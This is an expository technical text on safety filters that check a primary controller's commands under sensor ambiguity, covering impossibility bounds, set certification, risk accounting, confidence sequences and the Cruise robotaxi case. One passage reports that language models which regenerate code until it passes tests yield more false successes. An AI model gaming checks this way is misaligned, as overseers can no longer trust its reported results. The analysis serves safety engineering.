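With familiar obstacles, the ordinary filter reached the goal every time. The version with SCOD looks best on new obstacles, but its margin covered the distance error in only a fifth of cases. The measurement-robust theorem assumes that the margin covers the error, so its premise was false most of the time and it can't explain why there were no collisions. The other version's margin covered the error much more often but still missed it in 30% of cases, and that version usually got stuck.

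In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot used a colour camera, and its primary controller was designed to steer it into an obstacle. With familiar images, the ordinary filter allowed collisions in 2% of 100 runs. When the scene was as pale as in dense fog and a cube replaced the spherical obstacle, the filter allowed collisions in 97% of runs. Both adaptive filters prevented all collisions. But the robot had no goal to reach in this test, so it could have scored perfectly by standing still.

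The tests were also favourable because there was always exactly one obstacle, the filter knew its true size, and the network always output a position, so it could not miss the obstacle entirely. Yun and Azizan present their results as empirical and point out that safety depends on how well the score detects unfamiliar images. The ratio comes from familiar images and is not guaranteed to stay the same on unfamiliar ones. If the network gave a wrong position for a new kind of obstacle with high confidence, the score would be low and the margin small.

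## What ambiguous observations rule out, and how the risks add up

Two states can produce almost the same sensor readings and still require different decisions. Suppose the braking vehicle is moving at v = 1 and the filter's sensor readings are consistent with the wall being either 0.8 or 0.6 away. The primary controller commands full acceleration for one step of 0.1 time units. The vehicle can still stop after this step if the wall was 0.8 away, but it will crash if the wall was 0.6 away, because the step takes it to v = 1.1 and d = 0.495, where it needs 0.605 to stop.

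Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every filter in this position. Let x be a state in which a command is safe and x′ a state in which the same command is unsafe. The limit involves three numbers:

- α, the unsafe-admission risk, is an upper bound on the probability that the filter admits the command in state x′.
- β, the refusal rate, is an upper bound on the probability that the filter refuses the command in state x.
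- δ is the total variation distance between the observations in the two states, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any one event. It is 0 if the states look identical and 1 if their observations never overlap.

The theorem states that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof takes three steps:

1. In state x, the filter admits the command with probability at least 1 − β.
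2. The filter's decision depends only on its observations, and perhaps on random numbers of its own. The probability of admission therefore differs by at most δ between the two states, so in state x′ it is at least 1 − β − δ.
3. By definition, that probability is at most α. So α ≥ 1 − β − δ. ∎

Statisticians have long known this fact as a limit on tests between two hypotheses. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) states that every test makes at least one of the two possible errors with positive probability unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap. The proof holds for any sensor noise and any way of filtering the readings, so a larger neural network or a better estimator can't avoid the limit.

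### One reading, and many

Suppose the vehicle has a distance sensor whose error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. The distributions of readings for a wall 0.6 away and a wall 0.8 away cross at 0.7. A reading above 0.7 has a probability of 0.579 if the wall is 0.8 away and 0.421 if it is 0.6 away. The difference, about 0.16, is δ, so α and β add up to at least 0.84.

A filter that admits the command whenever the reading exceeds 0.7 reaches this limit exactly, with both error rates at 42%. If the designer allows an unsafe-admission risk of only 5%, the best possible rule admits the command only when the reading exceeds 1.42, and it refuses the safe command 89% of the time.

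Averaging independent readings separates the distributions. The last column of the table gives the lowest refusal rate that any rule can achieve with an unsafe-admission risk of 5%.

| Readings | δ | Smallest possible α + β | Refusal rate at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 80% |
| 25 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 36% |
| 68 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9% |

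Wan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, give the exact threshold behind the fourth row. To keep both error rates at 5%, the two states must be at least 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard errors apart, which takes 68 readings here. With a danger 0.2 away on each side, 82 readings are enough. The extra readings keep the refusal rate at 5%, since a safe state now has two chances of being refused. The unsafe-admission risk doesn't have to be divided, because each dangerous state must still pass its own test to be admitted.

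Taking 68 readings at ten per time unit requires 6.8 time units, but a vehicle at v = 1 reaches a wall 0.8 away in less than one time unit. The filter can use readings from earlier in the approach, but only if it has a precise value for how far the vehicle has moved since then.

More readings don't help when two states look identical to the sensor. Suppose the sensor may have a constant offset of 0.2. A vehicle 0.6 from the wall whose sensor reads 0.2 too far then produces the same distribution of readings as a vehicle 0.8 away with a perfect sensor. Here δ = 0 however many readings the filter takes, and α + β is at least 1, which a filter could achieve by ignoring the sensor and tossing a coin.

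A filter can also choose how it takes each reading, for instance by turning a camera or nudging the vehicle. For Gaussian errors, Wan and colleagues show that after T readings δ is at most √T/2 times the largest separation, in standard deviations, that any one way of taking a reading gives. This holds even if the filter uses earlier results to choose how it takes the next reading. If every available way gives a separation of zero, no sequence of them gives more.

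### Telling two states apart is not enough

Suppose the vehicle measures its distance to a marker on the road, but nothing measures the distance from the marker to the wall. In one state both distances are 0.4, and in the other both are 0.3, so the totals are again 0.8 and 0.6. With enough readings, the filter can distinguish these two states almost perfectly. But it still can't certify full acceleration, because when the vehicle is 0.4 from the marker, the wall may be only 0.2 beyond the marker, for a total of 0.6.

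Wan, Du and colleagues prove that this situation is typical whenever the sensors leave some combination of the unknowns unmeasured. Their example is a constructed model of a machine whose internal gap has thirteen unknown components. If the designer chooses sensors only to distinguish safe from unsafe states, the best choice is to measure the slope of the gap and nothing else. About eight slope measurements are then enough to test the clearance at a critical point, but no number of them can certify a restart that depends on that clearance, because they don't reveal the gap's average width. Moving 0.23% of the measurements to a full scan makes certification possible, although certification then takes 127 measurements.

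### Ways to live with ambiguity

The theorem rules out resolving an ambiguity that the observations leave open. It still allows safe operation, and Wan and colleagues list ways to achieve it.

**The design can exclude the dangerous state.** Suppose the vehicle started from rest at d = 1.75 and has accelerated fully for one time unit. Even if a slope added 0.2 to its acceleration throughout, it has moved at most 0.6, so the wall is at least 1.15 away. The filter can therefore rule out a distance of 0.6, whatever the sensor reads. The safety of this step now depends on the starting position and the disturbance bound being correct.

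**The filter can allow only actions that are safe in both states.** At v = 1, holding the speed for one more step is safe from 0.8 and barely safe from 0.6, and any amount of braking is safe from both. The filter can allow all of these commands without knowing which state the vehicle is in. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) derive a limit on performance that accounts for this possibility, because it depends both on how much information the sensor provides and on how well the robot could do without it. If one fixed sequence of manoeuvres always avoids the obstacles, the robot can avoid them even with a very noisy sensor.

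Suppose instead that the two positions are equally likely and that the vehicle must accelerate at 0.8 and brake at 0.6. Without a sensor reading, it chooses correctly half the time. With one reading, Majumdar and colleagues' upper bound on its success rate is about 0.60, and the best rule achieves 0.58.

If the vehicle might be only 0.5 from the wall, every command except full braking is unsafe in at least one possible state, so the filter rejects them all and the backup takes over. Wan and colleagues treat the backup as a separate mode with its own safety argument, which has to cover every state the vehicle might be in.

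**A designer can knowingly accept a bounded risk.** Suppose the vehicle is at 0.6 in only one approach out of 1,000. A filter that always admits acceleration has α = 1 and β = 0, so it satisfies the theorem, yet it causes a crash in only one approach out of 1,000. The theorem's α is the risk given that the vehicle is in the dangerous state, so it doesn't account for how rare that state is. A designer who relies on this rarity needs a trustworthy figure for it, and also a risk budget, because otherwise the vehicle can take the same risk an unlimited number of times.

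Hu's filter for the car and the pedestrian accepts risk in this way when it drops the Segway hypothesis at a probability below 0.2. From then on, the car prepares only for speeds of up to about 2 metres per second, although a Segway rider in the same model can reach 8 metres per second. This risk is considerable because the hypothesis could still have a probability of 0.19 when the filter drops it.

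### Why the filter must certify the whole set

The same Simplex proof covers every primary controller. Its test is exact, so proposing many commands doesn't help an unsafe one pass. A statistical test sometimes admits an unsafe command, and if a controller tries again after each refusal, the test will eventually admit one.

The example that Wan and colleagues give amounts to a drone in front of a fence with ten gaps, all of them too narrow. The filter has a separate noisy measurement of each gap, and it tests each one with a 5% chance of wrongly admitting it. If the primary controller proposes one gap after another until the filter admits one, the drone flies into the fence with probability

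1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

With 50 gaps the probability is 0.92. Many planners generate candidates until one passes, so this can happen even if the controller isn't malicious. The figure of 0.40 holds if the ten measurement errors are independent. It would be 0.50 if no two tests ever failed together, and 0.05 if they always failed together.

The share of admitted commands that are unsafe also depends on how often the primary controller proposes safe commands. Suppose the filter admits 95% of safe commands and 5% of unsafe ones. If half of the controller's proposals are safe, 5% of the admitted commands are unsafe. If only 1% are safe, 84% of the admitted commands are unsafe. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) sets out the same arithmetic for programs that generate many candidate answers and submit one that passes a check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) measured the effect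 in language models that keep writing code until it passes a set of tests. The easy tasks are solved early, so later successes are more often false. When false successes are harmful, further attempts soon do more harm than good.

The remedy is to certify all the admitted commands together. Before it considers any proposal, the filter computes a set A of commands that it is willing to admit. The event to control is B, that A contains at least one command that is unsafe in the true state. Wan and colleagues prove that the highest probability with which any primary controller can get an unsafe command through the filter is exactly the probability of B:

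1. If an unsafe command gets through, it was in A, so B has occurred.
2. Conversely, imagine a controller that knows both the true state and A. Whenever B occurs, it can propose an unsafe command from A, and the filter will admit it. ∎

Testing commands individually bounds the probability of wrongly accepting each one, but the bound needs to cover the probability of wrongly accepting any of them. In the fence example, each gap has a 5% chance of wrongly entering A, but the chance that A contains at least one gap is 40%.

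The filter can certify a whole set of commands by using statistics only to estimate the state. Suppose the vehicle at v = 1 gets a single reading of 1.45. The wall is then at least 1.45 − 1.645 × 0.5 ≈ 0.63 away, with 95% confidence. From 0.63, every command up to an acceleration of about 0.26 is safe for one step, so the filter admits exactly those commands. It makes a mistake only if the wall is closer than 0.63, and the chance of that doesn't depend on how many commands the controller proposes. An active set invariance filter with perfect state information already certifies a whole set, because its inequality defines a set of admissible commands.

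### Adding up the risks

Three kinds of failure can now lead to an accident during a mission:

- **Estimation failure:** at some update, the true state lies outside the region in which the filter believes it to be. Let Γ be a bound on the probability that this ever happens during the mission.
- **Admission failure:** at update t, the filter admits a command that is not safe from every state in that region. Let ε_t be a bound on the probability of this.
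- **Design failure:** the model, the disturbance bound or the backup turns out to be inadequate. Let η be a bound on the probability of this.

If none of these failures happens, every admitted command is safe from every state in the region, so it is safe from the true state. The backup also works whenever the filter calls on it, so the mission is safe. An accident therefore requires at least one of the failures, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

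P(accident) ≤ Γ + Σ ε_t + η.

The bound doesn't require the failures to be independent. It also stays the same if an engineer replaces the primary controller during a mission. A poor controller only makes the filter reject more commands and switch to the backup more often.

In the classical Simplex filter, the state is known and the test is exact, so Γ and every ε_t are zero and only η remains. If the disturbances are random, η must include the probability that they push the system out of its safe set.

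Only the admission risk in the formula grows with each update. Suppose Γ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, and the filter checks commands by simulating random samples, with a one-in-a-million chance ε_t of wrongly admitting a command at each update. At ten updates a second, an hour of operation has 36,000 updates and adds 0.036 to the total, more than three times the other two risks combined. If the filter instead uses an exact calculation, such as the one for the braking vehicle, every ε_t is zero and the total falls from 0.047 to 0.011. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend making the state estimate the only statistical part of the filter.

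### Coverage at every moment and in every coordinate

Γ covers the entire mission, while an ordinary 95% confidence region covers a single moment. The designer can add up the risks of the separate moments, but each region must then be much wider. To reach Γ = 0.05 over 36,000 updates, the designer can allow each region a miss probability of only 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. For a Gaussian error, this widens the region from 1.96 to 4.8 standard deviations on each side.

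Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct regions that satisfy

P(θ ∈ C_t for all t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where θ is the unknown quantity, C_t is the region after t readings and α is here the permitted chance of a miss. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, the difference from ordinary coverage is that "for all t" stands inside the probability. For readings with a standard deviation of σ, one such region is the average reading plus or minus

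1.7σ √((ln ln 2t + 0.72 ln(10.4/α))/t).

If the vehicle stands still and takes 100 readings with σ = 0.5, this gives an interval of ±0.20 for α = 0.05, compared with ±0.10 for an ordinary 95% interval. The best version in the paper stays within twice the ordinary width over five orders of magnitude in the number of readings.

The extra width matters because the time at which a filter acts depends on its readings. It admits an acceleration as soon as the readings look favourable enough, which is more likely to happen when errors make conditions look safer than they are. If the filter recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after each of 100 readings, the chance that at least one interval misses the true distance is about 37%. If it continues forever, a miss is certain. A time-uniform region remains valid no matter when the filter acts.

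These formulas are for a constant quantity, and extending them to the state of a moving vehicle requires further assumptions about its dynamics. For moving systems, *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) calibrates the confidence regions of Kalman-type filters both for each instant and for a whole trajectory.

Coverage also has to hold jointly across the state's coordinates. If an aircraft's state has 13 coordinates and the filter uses a separate 95% interval for each, the chance that all 13 intervals are right at a given moment is 0.95¹³, or about 0.51, if the errors are independent. If no two intervals are ever wrong at once, the chance is 0.35. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related can divide the 5% among the coordinates, which widens each interval from ±1.96 to ±2.89 standard deviations.

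If the errors are independent and Gaussian, a single ellipsoid around the estimate can replace the intervals. In 13 dimensions, it must extend 4.73 standard deviations in every direction to contain the true state with 95% probability. This is a larger margin than the intervals require if safety depends on one coordinate. But if safety depends equally on all 13, the box formed by the intervals requires a margin of 10.4 standard deviations, more than twice the ellipsoid's.

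### A single gate

The sum bounds the total risk only if every command passes through the filter. If the primary controller can reach the actuators directly in 1% of updates, nothing limits what it does in those updates. The filter's own rules can also create a bypass. For example, if the filter skips the check whenever the primary controller reports high confidence, a faulty controller that always reports high confidence is never checked. Letting the controller suggest which certified commands to consider is harmless, since this can only make the set smaller.

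Risk is harder to account for when separate actuators have their own filters. Suppose a car has one filter for its throttle and another for its steering. With an obstacle ahead, the throttle filter may allow acceleration because there is room to swerve, while the steering filter lets the car continue straight because there is room to brake. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they cause a crash. Wan and colleagues' theorem covers one filter, and they note that the risk would have to be worked out again for several.

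### A backup that also has to perceive

The impossibility theorem applies to the backup unless the same response is safe in all the states that the sensors can't tell apart. On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi couldn't stop in time and hit the pedestrian too. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, it then tried to move to the side of the road, pulling the person forward, and stopped on top of them.

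According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the vehicle could respond to a collision by pulling out of traffic or staying where it was, depending on factors such as the point of impact and how severe the collision appeared. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, but not when a person is lying in front of the car. The fallback therefore relied on perception to distinguish two states that required different decisions, and the limit on α, β and δ also applies to that distinction.

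In the risk account, such an error belongs in η. Cruise estimated that, before its software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even with a large fleet, the company could estimate this part of η only to within a factor of ten.

### Coverage for every primary controller

The bound Γ must hold whichever controller proposes the commands, because the controller influences where the system goes and what its sensors encounter. Suppose a camera's error stays within its bound in 95% of test drives, and most violations occur when the car faces a low sun. A new primary controller that often takes a westbound road in the evening can make violations common without proposing any command the filter would classify as unsafe.

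Standard conformal bounds don't meet this requirement because they hold only for the controller and filter running during calibration. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several fixes, including one that reweights old data to match a new controller and gives coverage on average over calibration sets. None of them works for an arbitrary replacement, and neither does the allowance that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add for the next change.

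The guarantee of set-membership estimation holds however the controller chooses its commands, because it depends only on the bounds on the sensor error and the disturbance. Statistical regions can also remain valid if their proof relies only on noise that the controller can't influence. Such proofs exist for some linear regression problems in which the controller can choose each measurement based on earlier ones. A camera's errors depend on where the vehicle goes, so a designer would need an error bound that holds everywhere the controller could take the vehicle.
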